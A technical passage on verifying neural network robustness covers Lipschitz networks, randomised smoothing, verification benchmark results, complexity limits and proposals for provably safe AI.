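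LipNeXt also avoids recomputing its orthogonal matrices from other parameters. At each training step, the optimiser multiplies the current matrix by a small rotation, which it approximates with a few terms of a series. Once per pass over the data, it replaces the result with the nearest orthogonal matrix. Hu and colleagues compared the networks on ImageNet, measuring training time on a machine with eight H100 GPUs:

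| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Minutes per pass | Certified at 36/255 | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 5.3 | 35.0% | 45.6% |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 10.5 | 37.6% | 49.3% |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | not reported | 40.7% | 52.3% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 8.9 | 40.3% | 55.9% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 17.8 | 41.2% | 57.0% |

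LipNeXt uses simpler arithmetic than BRONet, so it can train slightly faster even with 12 times as many parameters. But the larger LipNeXt, with 23 times as many parameters, certifies only half a point more than BRONet with generated images.

The advantage is greater at radius 1, for which Hu and colleagues trained separate networks. The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt certified 22.4% of images, compared with 14.2% for LiResNet, and its ordinary accuracy was 41.0%, compared with 18.8%. In tests on 400 of the 1,000 classes, certified accuracy rose from 22.9% to 30.0% as wider layers increased the number of parameters 16-fold. Each doubling of parameters added between 1.6 and 2 points, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. Going from 32 to 64 layers added 0.7 points, and going to 128 added nothing more.

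On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255, LipNeXt certified 73.2% of images without extra data and 81.7% with generated images and a larger network. The larger network's ordinary accuracy was 92.7%, close to that of an ordinary ResNet. A limit on sensitivity therefore need not reduce accuracy much when the radius is small and training data are plentiful.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing runs an unrestricted network on many copies of the image, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel value, and returns the class with the most votes. The certificate applies to the new classifier defined by this vote.

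Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if the leading class has probability p_A and the runner-up has p_B, the vote cannot change within the radius

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. In practice, the program replaces p_B with its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, which simplifies the radius to σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the radius is 0.64.

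The proof looks for the worst network that is consistent with p_A. In that network, a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change separates the two classes. Moving the image by a distance r towards the boundary lowers the leading class's probability from p_A to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ),

where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹. The result stays above one half exactly when r is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). No larger radius is possible from the class probabilities alone.

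Smoothing thus creates a Lipschitz limit. After conversion by Φ⁻¹, each class probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, whatever the original network. This limit is 2 for σ = 0.5 and 1 for σ = 1. More noise lowers the sensitivity but makes images harder to recognise.

### Sampling cost and the statistical guarantee

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so the program estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the leading class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on its probability. If the network assigns 99,000 of those 100,000 copies to that class, the lower bound is about 0.989, and the radius for σ = 0.5 is 1.15.

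The bound has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong for each image, because it depends on noise that the program draws at random. A correct certificate covers every image within the radius, whereas conformal inference covers only random images. Hu and colleagues argue that even this error rate is too high for security-critical uses. Drawing more samples can reduce it but not to zero.

The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all n votes agree, the program can only conclude, with 99.9% confidence, that p_A is at least 0.001^(1/n). The maximum radius is therefore 3.8σ with 100,000 samples and 3.2σ with 10,000, so a classifier with σ = 0.25 cannot certify any input at radius 1 with either sample size.

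With ResNet-50, certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on an RTX 2080 Ti. At that rate, the 50,000 validation images would take 64 days, so researchers usually test on a small sample. Prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, but the vote was too close for the program to return a class 12% of the time. With 10,000 copies, that fell to 1%.

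Recent work tries to reduce this computation. *RRISE* (2026) describes methods that take fewer samples for easy images or reuse results from related classifiers, though they still run the network on noisy copies. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) instead trains a proxy that estimates the certificate in one run. In one setting, this reduced the total from 2,000 runs to 51, most of them still needed for the vote. But the proxy limits only the average error and no longer provides a guarantee for each input.

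### Smoothing on ImageNet

Ordinary classifiers classify noisy images poorly, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, instead put a diffusion model in front of an existing classifier to remove the noise. The diffusion model had 552 million parameters and the classifier had 305 million, and neither needed further training.

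No denoiser works perfectly, and its mistakes can mislead the classifier. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, searched for the noise that caused the most harmful mistakes and trained the classifier on the resulting images. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, with ordinary accuracy in brackets:

| Method | Images tested | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 |
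|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on noise, 2019 | 500 | 49% (67%) | 37% (57%) | 19% (57%) |
| Diffusion model and existing classifier, 2022 | 1,000 | 71.1% (82.8%) | 54.3% (77.1%) | 29.5% (60.0%) |
| Classifier trained on denoising errors, 2025 | 100 | 74% (79%) | 64% (79%) | 40% (68%) |

The 74% comes from only 100 test images, so it has a margin of error of about nine points, and its lead at radius 0.5 is not reliable. At radius 1, however, both newer methods certify more than twice as many images as the largest LipNeXt. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the certification method, because the smoothed classifiers had extra training data that LipNeXt did not have. They also use 10,000 runs per certificate, while LipNeXt uses one.

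The best noise level, σ, varies from image to image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) adds a second smoothed network that chooses σ for each image. The certified radius is the smaller of the radius within which the chosen σ stays the same and the radius within which the predicted class does. On ImageNet, the method certified 60.6% of images at radius 0.5 and 17.0% at radius 2, compared with 64.4% and 0% for an existing classifier with σ fixed at 0.5. The second network increased certification time on CIFAR-10 by 60%, to 23 seconds per image.

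### Per-pixel bounds in high dimension

If each of d pixel values can change by up to ε, the whole image can move by a Euclidean distance of up to ε√d. A Euclidean radius R therefore guarantees a per-pixel ε of only R/√d. For an ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, √d is 388, so a radius of 1 guarantees only about two thirds of a brightness step per value.

This conversion can still give good results on small images. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, so ε = 2/255 requires a radius of 0.435. A fine-tuned version of the classifier that Carlini and colleagues tested certified 65.5% of images at radius 0.5, and so at least that many at ε = 2/255. The best CNN7 certified 65.1% at that ε. The smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy was 91.2%, 12 points above CNN7's, although it had been pretrained on a much larger dataset.

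At ε = 8/255, the required radius is 1.74. Sun and colleagues' method certified 8.8% at radius 1.75, compared with 35.8% for CNN7 at this ε. On ImageNet, the same ε would require a radius of 12.2. Even if all 100,000 votes agreed, σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

Other kinds of noise do not remove this problem. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, proved that any noise that protects every possible base classifier must grow in proportion to ε√d for almost all pixels. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, showed that the per-pixel radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d for a broad class of distributions, and that none of these distributions improves on Gaussian noise in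 this respect. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) leaves open one way to avoid the problem, which is to use more information about the base classifier than its class probabilities. Even so, converting Euclidean radii to per-pixel radii has given the best per-pixel results for smoothing, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026).

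Higher resolution can compensate for some of the loss. Cohen and colleagues point out that a larger picture of the same scene remains recognisable under more noise. If each pixel becomes four identical ones, averaging them halves the noise, so σ can double. Because √d also doubles, the per-pixel radius stays the same. This helps only if the extra pixels repeat information that was already there.

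The same conversion applies to Lipschitz networks built for Euclidean distance. With generated images, the best LipNeXt certified 55.8% on CIFAR-10 at radius 108/255. Covering ε = 2/255 requires a slightly larger radius, so its certified accuracy at that ε is at most 55.8%, at least nine points below CNN7's.

### How far these methods remove the problem of scale

The methods remove the computational obstacle. α-CROWN needed more than 4 GB of memory to store its slopes on a CIFAR-100 ResNet, while a Lipschitz certificate for a network with two billion parameters needs only the class scores. Extra outputs also add little work. If a segmentation network's whole output has Lipschitz constant 1, one run gives every pixel its own radius of m/√2, whereas a verifier would need separate bounds for each pixel. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) develops such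 certificates, using the convolutional network DeepLabV3 as its baseline.

The remaining drawback is lower accuracy. Even when trained for the smaller radius, the largest LipNeXt is 19 points less accurate on ImageNet than an ordinary ResNet-50. More parameters and data are narrowing the gap, but nobody has shown that they can close it on ImageNet.

The methods also do not verify networks already in use. A Lipschitz network must be trained from scratch, because the product bound for an existing VGG-16 would be useless. Smoothing can be applied to an existing network, but its certificate covers the vote over noisy copies of the input, not the network's own answer. Both methods are incomplete. When the margin or vote is too close, they return a small radius or none, without a counterexample to show whether the prediction is fragile.

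Lipschitz certificates can also be wrong because of rounding or faulty code. Brau and colleagues describe a program that certified 98.42% of MNIST images at radius 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded more often than would be possible if the certificates were correct. Power iteration, the usual method of estimating a matrix's largest singular value, approaches it from below, so stopping early makes the certified radius too large. Underestimating the value by 1% in each of 32 layers would inflate the radius by 38%. Gram iteration avoids this error by approaching the value from above. LipNeXt's 16-bit training is another source of error, because its certificates depend on the matrices remaining orthogonal after rounding.

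## What depth, nonlinearity and scale each contribute

Researchers have tried to verify networks with about a hundred to two billion parameters, and size is a poor guide to which ones a verifier can handle. The table below compares the main cases. For the competition benchmarks and CNN7, it gives the α,β-CROWN results that Ladner and colleagues reported in 2026.

| Network | Nonlinear operations | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Property | Method | Result |
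|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | ReLU, max pooling | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | Same class after pixel changes | Branch and bound | 18 of 18 proved |
| CIFAR-100 ResNets | ReLU | 2.5–32 million (sources differ) | 3,072 | Local robustness | Branch and bound | 127 proved, 33 counterexamples, 40 open |
| MobileNet | ReLU | 4.2 million | 150,528 | none | none | No known proof |
| EfficientNet-B0 | SiLU, sigmoid, products | 5.3 million | 150,528 | none | none | No known proof |
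| ConvNeXt-T | GELU, layer normalisation | 29 million | 150,528 | none | none | No known proof |
| Small vision transformers | ReLU, products, exponentials | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Local robustness, ε = 1/255 | Branch and bound | 123 of 200 proved |
| Reduced YOLOv2 | ReLU, sigmoid | unclear | 8,112 | At least one box finds the object | Branch and bound | 66 of 72 proved |
| Binarised traffic-sign networks | Sign, max pooling | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | Local robustness | Branch and bound | 0 proved, 36 counterexamples, 9 open |
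| CNN7 | ReLU | 17 million | 3,072 | Local robustness, ε = 2/255 | Branch and bound | 66.0% of test images proved |
| LipNeXt | Absolute value | 2 billion | all pixels | Euclidean radius 36/255 | Lipschitz constant | 41.2% of test images certified |
| Road-scene networks (cGAN) | ReLU, some attention | 0.5–68 million | 5 | Estimated distance close to the requested one | Branch and bound | 8 proved, 12 counterexamples, 1 open |
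| Two-Level Lattice networks | ReLU | up to 67 million | 2 | Output above or below a constant | Branch and bound | 20 proved, 12 counterexamples |

The rows differ in several ways, including the radius and how the proposers chose their images, so the table cannot show the effect of any one factor. Even the same benchmark can change from year to year. In 2025 one of the 18 VGG-16 properties was false, but in 2026 α,β-CROWN proved all 18. The images and pixels depend on a random seed, so the two years probably used different properties.

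The transformer row leaves out the higher score of ACT, a University of New South Wales tool that received credit for proving all 200 of these properties in 2026. That score is weak evidence because the benchmark excludes images with known counterexamples, so a tool that reported false proofs there would probably lose no points. ACT also proved only 35 of the CIFAR-100 properties, and the organisers counted ten of its answers on other benchmarks as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample.

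### One hidden layer is enough for NP-hardness

Sälzer and Lange proved that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer, so depth is not the source of the worst-case difficulty. The networks in the competition's SAT ReLU benchmark have one hidden layer. For a formula with v variables and c clauses, the network has v inputs and c + 2v hidden neurons, one for each clause and two for each variable to force its value to 0 or 1. The largest formulas have 100 variables and up to 500 clauses, so no network has more than 700 hidden neurons.

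Four tools solved all 100 instances in 2026. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns how the difficulty of the hardest cases grows. SAT solvers also quickly solve random formulas of this size.

### What extra layers do to the bounds

Depth makes verification harder mainly by loosening the bounds. For interval bounds, Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a growth factor of about ρ^k over k layers that all have the weight matrix W, where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of |W|, the matrix of the absolute values of W's entries. In the two-neuron VGG-16 example, ρ is 2, while the true ranges grow by a factor of only √2 per layer.

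Linear bounds lose precision only at unstable neurons, but Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* that this loss also builds up from layer to layer. If a neuron's input really lies in [0.1, 2], the neuron is always active and needs no relaxation. But if errors from earlier layers widen its bounds to [−0.1, 2.2], the verifier has to treat it as unstable, and the relaxation adds an error of up to 0.1, which loosens the bounds passed to the next layer.

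If depth were the main cause of loose bounds, a verifier that never branches should fall furthest behind on deep networks. The 2026 results for fully connected networks do not fit this pattern. SuperSimple uses α-CROWN without branching, and α,β-CROWN adds branching:

| Benchmark | Hidden layers | Inputs | Proved by SuperSimple | Proved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA image classifiers | 7 layers of 250 | 784 or 3,072 | 21 | 25 |
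| Aircraft collision avoidance | 6 layers of 50 | 5 | 54 | 139 |
| Sentence classifiers | 1 layer of 128 | 30 | 161 | 418 |

SuperSimple proved 84% as many properties as α,β-CROWN on the deepest networks and 39% as many on the shallowest. Two other differences probably matter more than depth. The collision-avoidance properties cover large regions of the input space, which leaves many neurons unstable, and two thirds of the CORA networks were trained to be easier to verify. The scores show that linear bounds can fail even on a network with a single hidden layer, but they don't rule out that depth makes verification harder.

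Depth also adds computation. To bound the neurons of one hidden layer, CROWN substitutes back through all the earlier layers, one at a time, so a chain of L layers needs about L²/2 substitutions. That is about 25 for a seven-layer network and 11,500 for a 152-layer network, before counting the size of each layer.

Das and colleagues studied a way to skip some of this work when many questions concern the same image. The verifier first finds a box of values, called a template, at an intermediate layer and proves that every point in it leads to the correct class. If the values for a later question all lie inside the template, the property holds and the verifier can skip the remaining layers. A template after layer 2 of 7 that covers 80% of the questions saves at most 0.8 · 5/7, or 57%, of the work.

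A template has to contain the values for many questions, so any neuron that is unstable for one question is also unstable in the template. If different questions make different neurons unstable, the template soon has too many unstable neurons for the proof to succeed. Das and colleagues found that the benefit of templates varied widely with the training method and the type of property. Their improved method, FastCert, decides whether and where to use templates, and was on average 1.13 times as fast as the earlier approach.

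A deep network can still be easy to verify if training has kept its bounds tight, as GPUPoly's proof for a 34-layer residual network showed. Depth multiplies errors that come mostly from unstable neurons.

### The limits of convex relaxation

In 2019 Hadi Salman and colleagues studied verification methods that relax each neuron separately. The triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU, so no such method can give tighter bounds than a linear program that uses the triangle for every neuron. They solved these linear programs for MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, using more than 22 CPU-years, but this closed little of the gap between what existing verifiers could prove and what attacks could break. They called this limit a convex relaxation barrier.

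The first worked example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) with both inputs in [−1, 1], shows the barrier. Its true maximum is 2, but the linear program gives an upper bound of 3, as linear bounds did, and no choice of slopes can lower it. The bound is 3 because the triangles allow each ReLU to output 1.5 at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.

A constraint on both neurons together can. Let z₁ and z₂ be the two ReLU outputs. Their sum is a convex function of the inputs, and at the four corners of the square it equals 2, 2, 0 and 0, the same values as x₁ + 1. A linear function that lies on or above a convex function at the corners does so everywhere in the square, so

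z₁ + z₂ ≤ x₁ + 1 ≤ 2.

This proves the exact maximum without any branching. The cutting planes in α,β-CROWN also combine several neurons.

Such multi-neuron constraints have limits too. Consider a network with one input x in [−1, 1] that computes z₁ = ReLU(x) and z₂ = ReLU(−x), and then

y = z₁ − ReLU(z₁ − z₂).

Here y is the smaller of z₁ and z₂, which is always 0 because at least one of them is 0. The possible pairs (z₁, z₂) form an L shape, from (1, 0) to (0, 0) to (0, 1). The smallest convex set containing the L is a triangle that includes (0.5, 0.5), where y is 0.5. A verifier that works one layer at a time therefore cannot prove that y stays below 0.5, even if it uses the tightest convex set for each layer.

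For this small network, relaxing both layers together would solve the problem. But in 2024 Yuhao Mao, Yani Zhang and Martin Vechev proved that for any fixed number of layers that a relaxation captures together, there are networks it cannot analyse exactly. They also found two remedies. One is to split the input set. In the example, splitting x at 0 leaves a straight segment in each half, which makes the bounds exact. The other is to add carefully chosen ReLUs to the network without changing its function, so more nonlinearity can make a network easier to verify.

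These theorems limit what a verifier can prove in one pass. Branching avoids those limits, which is why the leading tools all branch. The theorems do not determine how many cases a verifier must check for a particular network.

### Smooth activations and Tarski's problem

For ReLU networks, the worst case takes a long time but always ends. It is not known whether this holds for exact questions about networks with sigmoid activations. A sigmoid neuron y = σ(x) satisfies

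y · (1 + e^(−x)) = 1,

so a question about such a network is a question about real numbers with addition, multiplication and the exponential function. Alfred Tarski showed that an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication and comparison. He asked whether this remains true with the exponential function, and the question is still open. In 1996 Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie gave a positive answer that depends on Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory.

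An algorithm for Tarski's problem would settle every verification question about sigmoid networks. In 2023 Omri Isac and colleagues proved a converse for a set of activation functions that includes the sigmoid and tanh. An algorithm that could verify every network with these activations would also solve Tarski's problem.

This matters less in practice than it may seem. If the correct class leads by at least 0.001 everywhere in the input box, repeatedly splitting the box tightens the verifier's bounds until they prove the property. If the correct class falls behind somewhere, it also falls behind in a small region around that point, so a fine enough search finds a counterexample. The search can run forever only if the smallest lead in the box is exactly zero. Isac and colleagues also showed that an approximate version of the problem, which tolerates a small error, is NP-complete.

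The competition results support this distinction between what is possible in principle and what works in practice. In the ml4acopf benchmark, a ReLU network predicts how to run a power grid, and a second part uses sigmoids, squares, sines and cosines to calculate how far the prediction violates physical limits. These networks have up to 680,000 parameters and 402 inputs. α,β-CROWN proved 62 of the 69 properties and found counterexamples for six, so curved operations are manageable in networks of this size. EfficientNet-B0 has millions of these operations in sequence, and nobody has shown that the same methods work on it.

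### Quantised networks

Quantised networks use whole numbers, so Tarski's problem does not arise. They have finitely many possible inputs, so a verifier could in principle check them all. But in 2021 Thomas Henzinger, Mathias Lechner and Đorđe Žikelić proved that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. It includes all of NP, and most researchers believe it also contains much harder problems.

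With 8-bit numbers, a counterexample is short and anyone can check it by running the network, so the problem is in NP. Unless NP and PSPACE are equal, the theorem's PSPACE-hardness can only come from networks whose numbers are far too long to write out in full, so it does not imply that an 8-bit network is harder to verify than a ReLU network. In an ordinary 8-bit network, the practical difficulty is rounding, which adds many small jumps that a relaxation has to enclose.

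### Parameters and activations

The number of parameters has the weakest connection to difficulty. The Two-Level Lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT each settled all 32 properties, although the inputs could take any value between −2 and 2. The parameter count also exaggerates the size of these networks, because the proposer combined their parallel paths into ordinary fully connected layers, which added many zeros to the weight matrices.

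Activations matter more because the verifier has to bound each one, but their total number can still be a misleading measure of difficulty. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) suggests that a network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of which need branching, is probably much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that all need it.

A comparison of two versions of CNN7 comes close to isolating width. The figures come from the runs that Kaulen used to select his competition benchmark, and he trained all six networks with MTL-IBP:

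| Dataset and ε | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

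At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the wider network had more than twice as many timeouts, and its certified accuracy was almost six points lower. It may not be less robust. If every image that timed out were robust, the certified accuracies would be 74.6% for the wide network and 72.6% for the standard one. The verifier may simply have failed to prove robustness that was there. (The standard network's 66.04% also exceeds the 65.08% that AD-CERT reached at this radius.)

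At 8/255, the extra width did not change the number of timeouts. Training for this radius usually produces very tight intervals, so the verifier probably had few additional neurons to split. The same increase in width therefore had very different effects depending on how the network was trained.

### The number of inputs and the cGAN benchmark

The cGAN benchmark uses generated road scenes and is named after conditional generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce images that match a given condition while another learns to judge them. Here the condition is the distance to the vehicle. The images are 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 pixels, and the five inputs vary within small ranges. The property holds if the estimated distance always stays within a range slightly wider than that of the requested distance.

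The verifier has to bound every pixel of the generated image, but only five numbers determine those pixels. Kaulen and colleagues report that the perfect scores in 2025 consisted of 9 proofs and 12 counterexamples. In 2026, the best two tools settled 20 of 21 properties. The largest of these networks has about 900 times as many parameters as the largest in the vision transformer benchmark.

With so few inputs, a verifier can split the input box instead of the neurons. Halving the box along each of its d dimensions creates 2^d smaller boxes. With five inputs, one round of halving creates 32 boxes and four rounds create about a million, which a GPU can handle in batches. For a CIFAR-10 image, one round would create 2^3,072 boxes.

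Adding a generator usefully reduces the number of inputs, but the proof then covers only images that the generator can produce. A real camera image is almost never exactly one of these, and the proof does not cover attacks that change individual pixels.

The MetaRoom benchmark, by contrast, concerns movements of a camera indoors, so only one underlying number varies. The benchmark converts each movement into a range for every pixel value, which gives the verifier a box with 5,376 independent inputs. α,β-CROWN still settled 99 of the 100 properties because the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. In a malware benchmark with about 4,000 inputs, SuperSimple settled 149 of 150 properties without branching.

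A large number of inputs raises the number of cases that a verifier might need to check, but it is not enough to make verification hard, because a small input set or favourable training can leave few neurons unstable. With only a handful of inputs, the number of cases stays limited even when the bounds are poor.

### Complexity in terms of the number of inputs

The limits on the number of pieces given for VGG-16 are cases of a general formula. With d inputs and n neurons in the first hidden layer, the neurons divide the input space into at most

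C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons out of n. The network is linear in each region if it has only one hidden layer. For 1,000 neurons and five inputs, there are at most 8.3 trillion regions, while the number of on-off combinations is 2^1,000, or about 10^301. For a fixed d, the limit grows as the polynomial n^d, so a verifier could check every region in polynomial time.

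Each additional layer can divide every existing region again, so a network with L hidden layers of n neurons has at most about n^(dL) regions. This is polynomial in n if d and L are fixed, but the exponent soon becomes too large for the method to be practical. Real verifiers do better because good bounds settle many regions at once.

In 2025 Vincent Froese and colleagues proved that verification is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, d, even with one hidden layer. This is evidence that no algorithm has a running time like 2^d · n², where d affects only the factor in front, just as NP-hardness is evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm exists. Their result also implies that no algorithm can do much better than checking about n^d regions if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true.

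Under that hypothesis, solving 3-SAT takes exponential time in the number of variables. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with an algorithm that the computer scientist Lance Fortnow discussed in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The lower bound of about n^d is therefore no longer supported, but the refutation does not provide a faster verification algorithm. W[1]-hardness remains a theorem, though its practical meaning depends on the separate assumption that some problems in W[1] have no algorithms of the faster kind. The refutation did not settle that assumption.

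The NP-completeness result also still holds, because its proof does not assume the hypothesis. The new 3-SAT algorithm takes less than exponential time but more than polynomial time, so P versus NP remains open. The algorithm may not directly help verifiers either, because translating a network into a 3-SAT formula can add so many variables that the speedup disappears.

### ReluSplitter: the same function in a harder form

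When one network is harder to verify than another, there are many possible explanations. ReluSplitter rules out most of them by keeping the function, the property, the input set and the correct answer the same, so any extra difficulty must come from how the network represents the function.

A simple calculation shows how rewriting can turn a stable neuron into unstable ones. Take a neuron whose input y lies in [1, 3]. It is always active and returns y. But y is also equal to

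2 + ReLU(y − 2) − ReLU(2 − y),

and both of these ReLUs are unstable, because y − 2 can be positive or negative. A verifier could treat the original neuron as exact. For the new pair, the best upper line with slope 1 is y + 0.5. If a later layer subtracts y again, the true result cancels to 0 while the bound remains at 0.5. Splitting at y = 2 removes the error, at the price of an additional case. Repeating this for k neurons could require up to 2^k cases.

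Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen applied ReluSplitter to collision-avoidance networks and small image classifiers from earlier competitions. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled 77.7% of the resulting benchmark and PyRAT settled 35%. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120 instances of a new version, while SuperSimple proved only 28 of the 96 true properties. Branching can evidently overcome much of the difficulty that ReluSplitter adds, at least for networks of up to 625,000 parameters.

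These totals do not measure how much difficulty the rewriting added. The benchmark includes some original networks, its rewritten versions get three times the original time limit, and neither competition report gives separate results for the two groups. The instances also changed between 2025 and 2026, so the higher score does not reliably measure progress.

Even so, the construction shows that verification difficulty depends on more than the function a network computes. A designer can also change a network's structure to make it easier to verify. Merging RepLKNet's parallel branches tightens the interval bounds without changing the function, and the ReLUs that Mao, Zhang and Vechev add make exact analysis possible. Layer and neuron counts do not distinguish additions that make verification easier from those that make it harder.

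### Proposals to prove large AI systems safe

Some researchers hope to use formal proofs for AI systems far more capable than image classifiers. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a framework called guaranteed safe AI, which has three parts: a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification in that model. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm instead of certainty.

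Today's network verifiers would face every difficulty described above if applied directly to a large language model. Such models have many more parameters and activations than VGG-16, and their attention layers multiply activations by one another. It is also unclear how to express the property to be verified as a formula. An image classifier must give the correct class the highest score, but no comparable formula defines a harmless answer.

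NP-hardness is a weaker objection than it seems, because it concerns the worst case, and developers can choose an architecture and training method that make proofs easier. They may also not need to verify the large model itself. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI suggest that a powerful system could write a small program or controller together with a proof that a simple checker could check, so the system would not have to be trustworthy.

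Small control networks offer some support for this approach. In the cersyve benchmark, each network combines a controller, a model of the system it controls and a safety certificate. The properties must hold throughout a bounded region with two to six dimensions, not just near one example. Three tools settled all 12 properties in 2026, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six.

Sceptics object mainly to the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that a proof applies to a mathematical description, and that nobody has sufficiently accurate descriptions of the biological, social and physical processes through which advanced AI could cause harm. A benchmark for a flying drone shows the problem on a small scale. α,β-CROWN settled all 80 of the benchmark's stability properties, but the benchmark models the drone's movements with a small neural network that approximates the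 equations of motion. The proofs therefore apply to that approximation, and someone still has to establish how closely a real drone follows it.

Supporters reply that a world model can allow for uncertainty and need not predict everything, and that engineers already rely on approximate models with safety margins. This reply is most convincing where the physics is well understood and the possible actions are limited. For an AI system that talks to people or does open-ended research, the disagreement is about whether anyone can write an adequate model and specification, and a faster verifier would not resolve it.
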